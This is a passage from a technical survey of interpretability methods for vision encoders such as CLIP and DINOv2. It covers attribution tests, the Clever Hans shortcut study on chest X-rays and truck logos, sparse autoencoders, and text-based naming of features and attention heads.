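| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Single-part methods score 0.25 because of how the test is designed. They produce one map for the whole caption, so when the caption names all four objects, about a quarter of the map falls on the right photograph for any given word. This clearly shows the dog-and-cat problem, but it doesn't mean that single-part methods are useless when there is only one object to find.

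The pointing game also assumes that the encoder matches words to the right photographs. If the encoder confuses a fish with a balloon, a faithful explanation should show the confusion and will lose points for it, so the masking tests are better evidence of faithfulness. The two kinds of test can give different results. The integrated-Jacobian method had the highest four-object score in the 2025 paper's pointing game, 0.92, but did poorly when parts were added or removed. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method leaving out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the same input.

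Their method revealed an error in CLIP's matching. In one image, the strongest interaction linked the text fragment "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar".

### Clever Hans in chest X-rays

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) used BiLRP to look for similar shortcuts in encoders. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute to which several of the researchers belong. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

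The researchers simulated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of Covid-19 patients were available. They combined 2,597 X-rays without Covid-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, 342 with the disease and 193 without. They passed all the X-rays through PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, and trained a classifier on the resulting representations.

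On the test set, the classifier reached 88.6 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the healthy cases as positive. The test set contained only 25 healthy GitHub cases, so that is about ten errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Even 20 per cent would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool, and it isn't visible in the overall score.

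BiLRP suggested why a Covid classifier failed on GitHub X-rays of healthy patients. When researchers used it to explain the similarity between pairs of Covid-positive X-rays, the highest scores linked written annotations that appeared in both images. Every positive case came from GitHub, so anything that identified the source also helped to predict the disease. BiLRP could reveal this problem without a trained classifier or records of where each image came from.

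Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come more from how an encoder is trained than from the data. The X-ray experiment can't establish this, because it used one encoder and a dataset in which source and disease were confounded. Their comparison of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on the same photographs is more informative. Barlow Twins matches two views of an image, as SimCLR does, but prevents collapse differently. Classifiers on each representation had to distinguish eight kinds of truck or sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet.

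For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity depended on a written logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. In photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people, and CLIP especially to their faces. The researchers then built test sets in which these cues no longer helped. They added the logo to every truck photograph, and for fish they kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes.

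| Encoder | Trucks: accuracy on original images / with logo on every image (%) | Fish: accuracy on original images / only images with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 / 80.5 | 86.5 / 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 / 74.5 | 82.2 / 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 / 80.2 | 83.1 / 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 / 83.2 | 86.2 / 84.2 |

The truck results confirm the BiLRP maps, since the logo harmed CLIP and barely affected the others. The fish results are less clear. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points, so photographs with people may simply be harder. CLIP lost little more than that (2.7 points), and only Barlow Twins lost much more (7.5 points).

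According to the researchers, each training method rewards different cues. A person in the centre of a photograph is useful to SimCLR and Barlow Twins because they often appear in both crops. Printed words and recognisable faces help CLIP match an image with its caption. This explanation fits the results well. All the encoders used the same convolutional architecture, ResNet-50, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves open how a vision transformer such as DINOv3 would behave.

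Kauffmann and colleagues also describe the encoders as unresponsive to fish, but the maps support this only for similarity. Classifiers using the same representations chose correctly among sixteen kinds of fish more than 80 per cent of the time, and at least 75 per cent of the time when every photograph contained a person. The representations must therefore have contained information about the fish, but it contributed little to the inner product, much as information about objects contributed little to TokenCut's comparisons of DINOv3 patches.

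To repair CLIP, the team found and removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A newly trained truck classifier then scored 85.2 per cent on the original photographs and 85.0 with the logo, so the repair had almost eliminated the weakness without reducing accuracy. Repairing the encoder benefits every later application, but some applications need to read text, and an encoder without these channels would probably be worse at it. The main results include a repaired score only for trucks, not for the X-rays, where a repair would matter most.

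### Which property of the region matters

An attribution map shows where the relevant information is, but not which property of that region the encoder responded to. CLIP could have responded to the letters, colours, sharp edges or corner position of the logo on the garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every photograph showed that it mattered, but it introduced all of these properties at once. To separate them, the researchers could have added a patch of the same size and colours without letters, or the same words in another typeface.

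Attributions are sometimes more specific when the input is described differently. Kauffmann and colleagues showed this for systems that detect faulty products by comparing a photograph with photographs of good ones. The simplest system, D2Neighbors, compares pixel values directly. Kauffmann and colleagues rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and attributed the system's output to pixels and waves together. A map of the pixels' contributions alone mostly highlighted the actual defects but gave some weight to the background. The combined analysis showed that the background's contribution came mainly from the finest patterns, which are largely noise.

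This led to the prediction that the system would fail if something removed the fine detail. The researchers switched to a better method of shrinking photographs, which smooths them slightly. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a stronger system built on a frozen encoder, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When they blurred every image before analysis, the F1 scores under the new resizing method were 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore.

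Splitting an image into frequencies separates fine detail from coarse, but it can't separate a logo's wording from its colour. To separate those, an analyst has to edit one property at a time and measure how the similarity changes, use attribution over a sparse autoencoder's learned features, or make edits with a decoder trained after the encoder.

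## Decomposing representations with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help tell whether CLIP responded to the letters of the truck logo or to its colours. It rewrites a patch's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and one of those directions might be active on lettering of any colour. An SAE needs no labels for training, so it can also reveal properties that nobody thought to probe for.

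### Why single neurons mix meanings

The simplest unit to examine is a single coordinate of the representation, also called a neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a different direction for each property, with the directions overlapping a little.

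Suppose a representation has two neurons and stores three properties: "dog" along (1, 0), "grass" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "snow" along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three properties and the second with two, so neither has a single meaning. An analyst who knows the directions can still read the representation by taking its inner product with each. A patch of pure grass scores 1 for grass and −0.5 for the other two. When dog and grass occur together, each reduces the other's score to about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few properties are present at once. More dimensions also help, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

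The linear representation hypothesis says that real networks work this way. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, define it by writing a token's vector $h$ as a weighted sum of directions,

$$h = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

with far more directions than dimensions, no two directions close to parallel, and only a few non-zero weights $z_j$ for any one token. In its popular form, the hypothesis adds that each direction corresponds to a human concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the three mathematical conditions don't guarantee this.

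### The equations and the TopK rule

An SAE estimates the directions and weights from data. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D z + c$$

The matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ produce one activation per feature, and ReLU sets negative activations to zero. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. Training minimises

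$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises activity. This penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. The TopK rule avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If five features have activations of 4.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then with $k = 2$ the first two keep their full strength. A version called BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, so a cluttered patch can use more features than a patch of plain sky.

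Papers on SAEs usually call $D$ a decoder, but it outputs another vector, as unreadable as the original, so an SAE doesn't replace an image decoder. Analysts find out what a feature responds to by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly. They need an image decoder trained afterwards to see how a picture changes with the feature.

### Training on patch tokens

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers. Their set-up for the mid-sized DINOv3 is typical. They ran the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the frozen encoder and took every patch token from the last layer. With 196 patches per image, that makes about 251 million vectors of 768 numbers each, or 385 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

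Other researchers use fewer tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) samples four random patches per image. Neighbouring patches are alike, so *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shuffles the patch vectors of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 before training. CLS tokens may need their own dictionary. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) trains separate but linked dictionaries for the CLS and patch tokens of DINOv2, allowing 96 active features per CLS token and 12 per patch.

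Colin and colleagues used a dictionary of 7,680 features, ten times the representation's width of 768. They set $k$ to 38, so each patch activates about half a per cent of the dictionary.

Some features stop activating on any input. Under the TopK rule, these dead features don't affect the output, so ordinary training can't revive them. Ro and colleagues describe a common remedy, an extra loss that trains the most promising dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, $h - \hat{h}$. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead adds a tiny amount to the input of every feature that was inactive in a batch.

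The last step is to score the reconstruction with $R^2$, the share of the variance between token vectors that the reconstruction explains. Colin and colleagues also trained a second SAE on each encoder with a different random seed. They counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity to some feature in the second dictionary was above 0.5.

| Encoder (all of width 768) | $R^2$ | Dead features (%) | Stable features (%) |
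|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.0 | 76.6 |
| CLIP | 0.73 | 2.5 | 50.1 |
| Transformer trained with labels | 0.72 | 0.0 | 80.4 |

With 38 active features per patch, the SAE leaves 18 per cent of the variance in DINOv3's vectors unexplained, and that remainder may contain more than noise. $R^2$ measures explained variance, so an SAE can score well while losing a property that accounts for little of the variance. To check for this, an analyst can train a probe for the property on the original vectors and test it on the reconstructed ones. Conversely, DINOv2's outlier tokens have such large norms that they can dominate the squared error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies this problem on DINOv2 models with and without registers.

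Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Colin and colleagues report 0.80 for DINOv2 with 38 active features, while *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 0.96 for a DINOv2 model of the same size with 32 active features. Differences in layer, preprocessing or the definition of the score could explain the gap.

### What the variants repair

Half of DINOv3's features had no match in the second run, even at a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5, which allows an angle of 60 degrees. That threshold is still far above chance, since the best match among 7,680 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. Reconstruction quality does not reveal this instability. In *Beyond SAEs*, TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had $R^2$ between 0.96 and 0.98 but scored from 0.67 to 0.89 on one measure of agreement between runs.

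Archetypal SAEs address instability by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This restriction removes many of the alternative dictionaries that would rebuild the data about equally well. Fel and colleagues used this method with averages over 128,000 cluster centres. Anyone who reports a single feature from any type of SAE should retrain the SAE with another seed and check that the feature reappears.

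Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from nested Russian dolls, address a fault called absorption. Suppose one feature represents birds and another chickens. On a chicken, the chicken feature can carry the general bird information as well, which frees one of the $k$ places for something else. The "bird" feature then stays inactive on some birds, and its name becomes misleading. One Matryoshka design counters this by requiring the first $m$ features to rebuild the vector without the others, for several values of $m$:

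$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| h - c - \sum_{j \le m} z_j d_j \Big\|^2$$

The smallest group of features must roughly reconstruct the whole vector, so it tends to learn general features, and later groups add detail. Another design nests the sparsity levels instead, requiring the autoencoder to reconstruct the vector from its few strongest features as well as from a longer list.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared both designs with a plain TopK SAE and three other types. They treated one feature as the parent of another if it was usually active whenever the other was. On CLIP, nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels. The nested-sparsity design was the exception, with 1,147 of 3,341 features at depth three or more, compared with 80 of 2,120 for TopK.

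The Matryoshka designs reduced absorption without eliminating it. Even when parent and child features were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The design with nested dictionaries also learned mostly vague features. Results on DINOv2 followed the same pattern, so SAE training is a more likely cause than the encoder. But the encoder affects what the hierarchies contain. On CLIP, one parent feature covered swimming pools and billiard tables, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for both.

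Universal SAEs let analysts compare encoders. If an analyst trains a separate dictionary for each encoder, the dictionaries don't show which feature of DINOv2 corresponds to which feature of SigLIP. A universal SAE trains on several encoders jointly. The encoders share one list of activations, and each has its own dictionary that reconstructs its vector from that list. Ro and colleagues describe this as a way to study features that models learn in common. Joint training could also force a match between features that are only loosely related, so shared features are worth checking against separately trained dictionaries.

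In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) address features whose active patches are scattered across an image. They group patches by attention and position, and favor features that cover a whole group. They tested the method on a vision-language model that generates text, so its benefit for an encoder alone is unknown.

### DINOv2's features in three tasks

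Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 features for a DINOv2 model with registers and width 768. On average, only eight features are active per token, and the reconstruction $R^2$ is above 0.88. They then asked which features matter for classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

For each task they trained a linear model on the frozen encoder. If $w$ is the weight vector for one output, such as the score for "rabbit", then

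$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_j z_j \,(w \cdot d_j)$$

up to a constant. A feature's importance is its average activation multiplied by $w \cdot d_j$, so a feature counts for little if it is rarely active or if its direction doesn't affect the output.

Classification used the widest range of features. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature. It was active over much of the image but not on the animal, and this activation disappeared when they masked the animal out. A heatmap of such a feature would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

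Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a learned negation, "the object is present, but not here". The masking experiment shows that the features depend on the object, but the SAE's sparsity might explain why they are inactive on the object itself. Only about eight features can be active per token, so on patches that show a rabbit, features for ears and fur may push out a general "rabbit in this image" feature. Looking at the activations before the TopK step would help decide between the two explanations.

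For segmentation, the 50 most important features all followed the edges of objects. For depth, the researchers altered photographs to remove particular cues, such as by applying a blur that suppresses shadows, and recorded which features changed. The important features fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture, although some features responded to more than one cue. The dictionary thus suggests which cues the encoder uses to represent depth, whereas a probe for distance would have shown only that depth is recoverable.

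Hundreds of features were active only on registers. They responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, which fits the earlier evidence that registers store global information. Only one feature was exclusive to the CLS token, but the token may still hold much information of its own. It supplied just one in 261 training vectors, and reserving features for such a rare token does little to reduce an SAE's training loss.

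### Directions, blocks or regions

Some properties of the same dictionary are reasons to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. Its directions overlapped more than random ones would. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. Three features were active across the whole dataset, which violates sparsity, and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Position was also prominent in the white-noise tests of DINOv2.

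Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. A token for a rabbit's fur might be a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, plus a mixture of colours that is mostly brown, plus a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. In symbols,

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where $S$ is a small set of active groups and the $a_{ij}$ are landmark vectors, or archetypes, in group $i$. Because the weights in a group add up to 1, each group's contribution stays within a convex region whose corners are among the archetypes. Under the linear hypothesis, a vector can always move further in the "rabbit" direction. Here it can go no further than the rabbit archetype.

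The theoretical argument is that attention sums the heads' weighted averages of value vectors, which gives exactly the form in the equation. But this is true of every transformer, including an untrained one, and the value vectors change with each image, so the argument doesn't show that training produced a fixed set of meaningful archetypes. A token's final vector also includes contributions from MLPs and earlier layers.

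The experiments are suggestive, but Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that several other geometries could produce it. A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. Ten archetypes per image also reconstructed the image's tokens more accurately than the SAE did, but the comparison favours the archetypes because the researchers fitted them to each image separately, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Patches from one image vary along few directions, so other methods fitted to a single image might do just as well. Fel and colleagues also prove that one generally can't recover the groups from one layer's vectors alone, which would make the hypothesis hard to use even if it is correct.

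A less radical alternative keeps the sum but replaces each direction with a block of several directions. Some properties need more than one dimension. The angle of a clock hand, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it forms a circle. An ordinary SAE has to cover the circle with many separate features, each for a narrow range of angles, and an analyst may not notice that they belong together. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) fits blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions to DINOv3's patch tokens and compares the block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to encode the data. The number of dimensions can then be chosen by measurement. Until that number is known for a given property, it is better to treat SAE features with similar meanings as possible parts of one concept.

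### Features that match categories

Olson and colleagues tested whether SAE features correspond to categories that people already use. ImageNet's thousand classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy in which a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every class that activates it. Ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate the feature. If a feature is active on three classes and the smallest category containing them has four, its coverage is 0.75.

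They trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of all 40 layers of the largest DINOv2 and counted the features with coverage above 0.99.

| Units | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original DINOv2 units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The gap isn't explained by there being eight times as many SAE features as original units, because about 60 original units would have passed at the SAE's rate. At the random vectors' rate, fewer than one would be expected to pass, so the original units did no worse than random directions.

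The count of 479 overstates how many broad categories the SAEs found, because a feature that is active on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1. But in layer 36, 90 features with full coverage responded to more than one class, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships, even though neither the SAE nor DINOv2 was given these categories. Only about one feature in a thousand passed, but the measure is strict. One stray class can move the common category far up the hierarchy, and many useful features, such as those for edges or shadows, have no WordNet category.

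### Scope and change during training

Coverage depends on what a feature means, but two features with the same name can draw on different amounts of the image. A "dog" feature might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. Ro and colleagues measure this by taking two crops of a photograph, shifted by one patch, so that most patches appear in both with identical pixels but slightly different surroundings. They compare a feature's activation maps over the shared patches and calculate how far the activity would have to move to turn one map into the other. A feature is local if its map barely changes and global if its map shifts a lot.

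In CLIP-B/16, 17,329 features were local and 7,247 global. Global features were about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on ordinary ones, which again links outliers to information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group from the patch tokens and trained linear models on the rest. Removing the local features lowered the segmentation score from 25.9 to 11.7 and classification accuracy from 74.8 to 64.9 per cent, while removing the global ones raised both slightly. Part of this difference may be due to the local group being more than twice as large. Removing equally many random features would test this. In a CLIP model with larger input images, however, classification improved when either group was removed.

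In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features across layers and training epochs. They trained an SAE on the CLS token at each combination of layer and epoch, and treated two features as similar if they ranked the same images highly. To avoid mistaking an SAE's instability for a change in the network, they also applied one fixed SAE to the other layers and epochs, and kept the higher of the two similarity scores. Features changed layers mostly early in training and moved towards earlier layers more often than deeper ones, and deep layers settled first. Taking the higher score makes false disappearances less likely, but the best of thousands of candidate matches can also look good by chance.

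### Interpretability and simpler methods

Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that people can understand a dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained with labels, all of which reached a reconstruction $R^2$ of at least 0.89. They also measured how well a language model could predict each feature's activations from a short description. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and was not closely related to reconstruction, sparsity or any other standard measure.

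Their TopK SAEs scored worst, at 0.02 to 0.16, but they kept about 20 per cent of features active, compared with 0.5 per cent in Colin and colleagues' set-up. Sparser dictionaries may therefore score higher. The sparsest type in the study, with 0.8 per cent of features active, scored 0.28 to 0.43. Sparsity can't fully explain the scores, though, because ReLU SAEs with half their features active scored 0.15 to 0.35.

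SAEs also have a mixed record against the simplest baseline, the original vectors. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs using either DINOv2's CLS token or the SAE activations computed from it, then tested them on other kinds of images.

| Test images | DINOv2 (%) | DINOv2 with SAE (%) | CLIP (%) | CLIP with SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
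| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features often improve accuracy, but the largest change in their table is a loss of 8.8 points on artistic images. For a ResNet trained with labels, the SAE lowered accuracy on every test. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the baseline. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors, so the gains probably come from sparsity rather than from the larger number of inputs to the classifier.

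These results are a good reason not to use an SAE for a property that the analyst can already label. A probe is trained directly on that property, while an SAE learns whichever features reduce the reconstruction error. But a probe could not have found the "Elsewhere" features, because nobody would have known to label them. Once an SAE has produced a candidate feature, the analyst can build a labelled test for it and apply the same controls as for any probe.

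## Naming features and testing whether people understand them

A sparse autoencoder turns each of DINOv3's patch tokens into a short list of numbered features. An analyst has to name a feature, such as feature 3,051, before using it in an explanation. DINOv3 has no vocabulary, so the name must come from a person, a captioning model or another encoder that learned from text. If the name is wrong, the error may come from that source, or the feature may have no simple meaning.

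### Top images, captions and word lists

The simplest way to name a feature is to show someone the images that activate it most and ask what they have in common. This is slow for thousands of features, so researchers have automated it. Network Dissection (2017) uses photographs in which annotators have outlined and labelled many concepts. It marks the areas where a neuron's activation is among its strongest 0.5 per cent and gives the neuron a label if those areas overlap enough with the label's outlines. It can find only concepts that the annotators outlined. MILAN (2022) trains a captioning model on people's descriptions of top-activating images. It isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) found that its descriptions were often too generic or even wrong.

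Their own method needs no outlines or descriptions, because CLIP supplies the link between images and words. It has three steps:

1. Run a set of images and a list of words through CLIP, and record how similar each image is to each word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record how strongly each one activates the feature.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the activations.

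There are several ways to define the best match. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the feature. A better score for a word $t$ starts from the set $B$ of top-activating images:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x \in B} \log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $x$, and $p(t)$ is the word's probability in general. The second term penalises words that fit almost anything. Suppose that CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 on each of five top images, and that their general probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 0$, "animal" scores higher, at −3.5 against −4.6 for "dog". With $\lambda = 1$, "dog" scores higher, at 0.02 against −1.2 for "animal". The choice between a broad and a narrow name therefore depends partly on $\lambda$,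 which has nothing to do with the feature. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a version that weights the images instead of dividing them into top images and the rest.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output neurons of networks trained with labels, where the correct name is known. In a network that recognises places, it found the exact name of 58 per cent of the neurons tested, against 44 per cent for Network Dissection. Its accuracy depended heavily on the list of words it chose from. For an ImageNet classifier, the average similarity between the chosen and the correct name was 0.97 when the list was the thousand class names, but 0.53 when it was 20,000 common English words. Hidden neurons have no known correct names, so they judged the names of 500 random hidden neurons and found 65.5 per cent to be a good match.

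CLIP-Dissect uses only how strongly a feature responds to each image, not where in the image it responds. This would be a problem for the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, which are active around an animal but not on it. Their top images all show rabbits, so CLIP-Dissect would probably call them "rabbit".

If a model has its own text encoder, that encoder can be used to name its features without an outside namer. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to produce sparse features directly, then runs 98,619 words through its text encoder and names each feature after the words that activate it most. The feature that responds to the word "dog" also responds to photographs of dogs, dog logos and images of the printed word. DINO and the JEPAs were trained without text, so they have no text encoder to use this way.

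*SPARC* (2025) retrieves whole captions for DINO's representations, using SAEs whose features correspond across models. In one example, the top five captions all mention snowy mountains and sky, and three also mention people. A caption describes everything in a photograph, so we can't tell from the list which of these things the features encode.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector by attention head

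Text can also name parts of the encoder itself. The residual stream makes this possible, because a token's final vector is a sum of updates. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote CLIP's image vector as

$$f(x) = r(x) + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}(x)$$

The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the CLS token from patch $i$, and $r$ combines the token's starting vector with the MLPs' contributions. Every term lies in CLIP's shared image-text space, so its similarity to a sentence is easy to compute. Summing the terms for one head gives that head's contribution, and summing them for each patch gives a map of where in the image the similarity to a caption comes from.

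To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced some of them with their average over many images. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large effect. These results concern only direct contributions, so an early MLP may still be essential because later layers use its output.

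The researchers named the 64 heads in these four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan. For each head, it searches 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT, for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's contribution across images. It then removes that direction from the contributions and from the other sentences, and repeats the search. One head's list included "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", so the researchers labelled it "shapes". They labelled another "counting" because its list began with "image with six subjects" and "image with four people". That list also included "an image of the number 3" and "the number fifteen", so the head may respond to printed numerals as well as to quantity.

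The model still reached 72.8 per cent accuracy with each head's contribution reduced to 60 sentence directions and everything outside these heads fixed at its average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each head works with value vectors of 64 numbers. Its output can therefore vary along only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different sentences would cover most of them. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list length tested, including lists of ten.

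Gandelsman and colleagues tested the names more directly on the Waterbirds dataset, which shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. These images mislead models that rely on the background. When the researchers neutralised the heads they had labelled as responding to location, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Neutralising ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five trials. In the largest model, neutralising the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. Many heads had no clear role. They may have none, the sentence list may have lacked the right words, or several heads may share one role.

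Newer methods express the whole image vector as a mixture of words. SpLiCE, from 2024, looks for a few words whose text vectors add up to the image's vector. An exact match is generally impossible because CLIP's image and text vectors have different geometries. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns a rotation of the text vectors and requires mainly that similar images remain similar after reconstruction. Its training also encourages similar word weights for videos from the same kind of place. A kitchen clip might then receive the word "food" partly because other kitchen clips do, so a user should check a surprising word against the clip.

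### Carrying the names to DINO

DINO's image vector is also a sum over heads and layers, but no text encoder shares its space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, learn a translation. They split the vector into components $c_1, \ldots, c_N$, 65 of them for DINO and DINOv2, and fit one linear map $f_i$ to each by minimising

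$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \|f_i^\top f_i - I\|$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The first term makes the translated components add up to something close to CLIP's vector. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor direction of a component into a major one, and TextSpan would then name the component after a property that hardly matters to it. The fitting needs only images, with no captions or labels.

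The researchers measured what this translation loses on DeiT, a transformer trained to recognise ImageNet classes. DeiT has its own vector for each class, so TextSpan can name its components without CLIP. Of the ten class names this gave each component, on average 18.5 per cent also appeared in the list obtained through CLIP. With a single map shared by all components, the overlap was 8 per cent. Two random lists of ten from a thousand classes would share about 1 per cent, so the translation preserves some information, but most of the exact names changed. Near-synonyms counted as misses. The same test can't be run on DINO, which has no class vectors of its own.

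The names seem more reliable for sorting components into broad groups. For a handbag with a leopard print, the components that scored highest for "pattern" retrieved pictures of leopards, while those for "fabric" retrieved other glossy bags. CLIP helped choose the components, but the comparison between images used DINO-style vectors without any translation, so the specialisation must already exist in the encoder. However, the researchers tuned the number of components separately for each image, which makes such examples look better.

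They also removed ten components associated with location and tested the models on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 80.0 to 91.1 per cent for DINO and from 96.7 to 97.8 per cent for DINOv2. Removing random heads had improved one of Gandelsman and colleagues' models by 10 points, so some of DINO's gain could be unrelated to location.

A translated name can express only what both encoders represent. If DINO has separate features for two kinds of bark and CLIP does not, both DINO features will get the same name. A translated name can also reproduce CLIP's confusions. For example, a DINO feature for swimming pools could get its name from the CLIP feature that Grandien and colleagues found for both pools and billiard tables.

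### Named components and CLIP's mistakes

Attribution becomes easier to read when it is divided among named features instead of pixels. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 30,000 features on the final CLS tokens of several CLIP models. They named the features with a second, smaller CLIP model. For each feature, they averaged this model's vectors for the top-activating images and chose the label with the most similar text vector. They also subtracted the similarity to an empty caption from each label's score. This doesn't change which label is chosen, because the amount is the same for every label, but if the chosen label's score is negative, no label fits better than the empty caption.

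The number to explain is $y$, the similarity between an image and a caption. If $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, its contribution is approximately

$$R_j \approx a_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

which estimates how far $y$ would fall if the feature were switched off.

To find surprising contributions, they first recorded the mean and standard deviation of each feature's contribution on images that show the named class. They then flagged features that contributed more than three standard deviations above that mean on other images that CLIP confidently matched with the caption. Suppose a feature for building machinery has a mean contribution of 0.01 to the caption "crane" on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A contribution of 0.04 on a photograph of a building site is six standard deviations above the mean.

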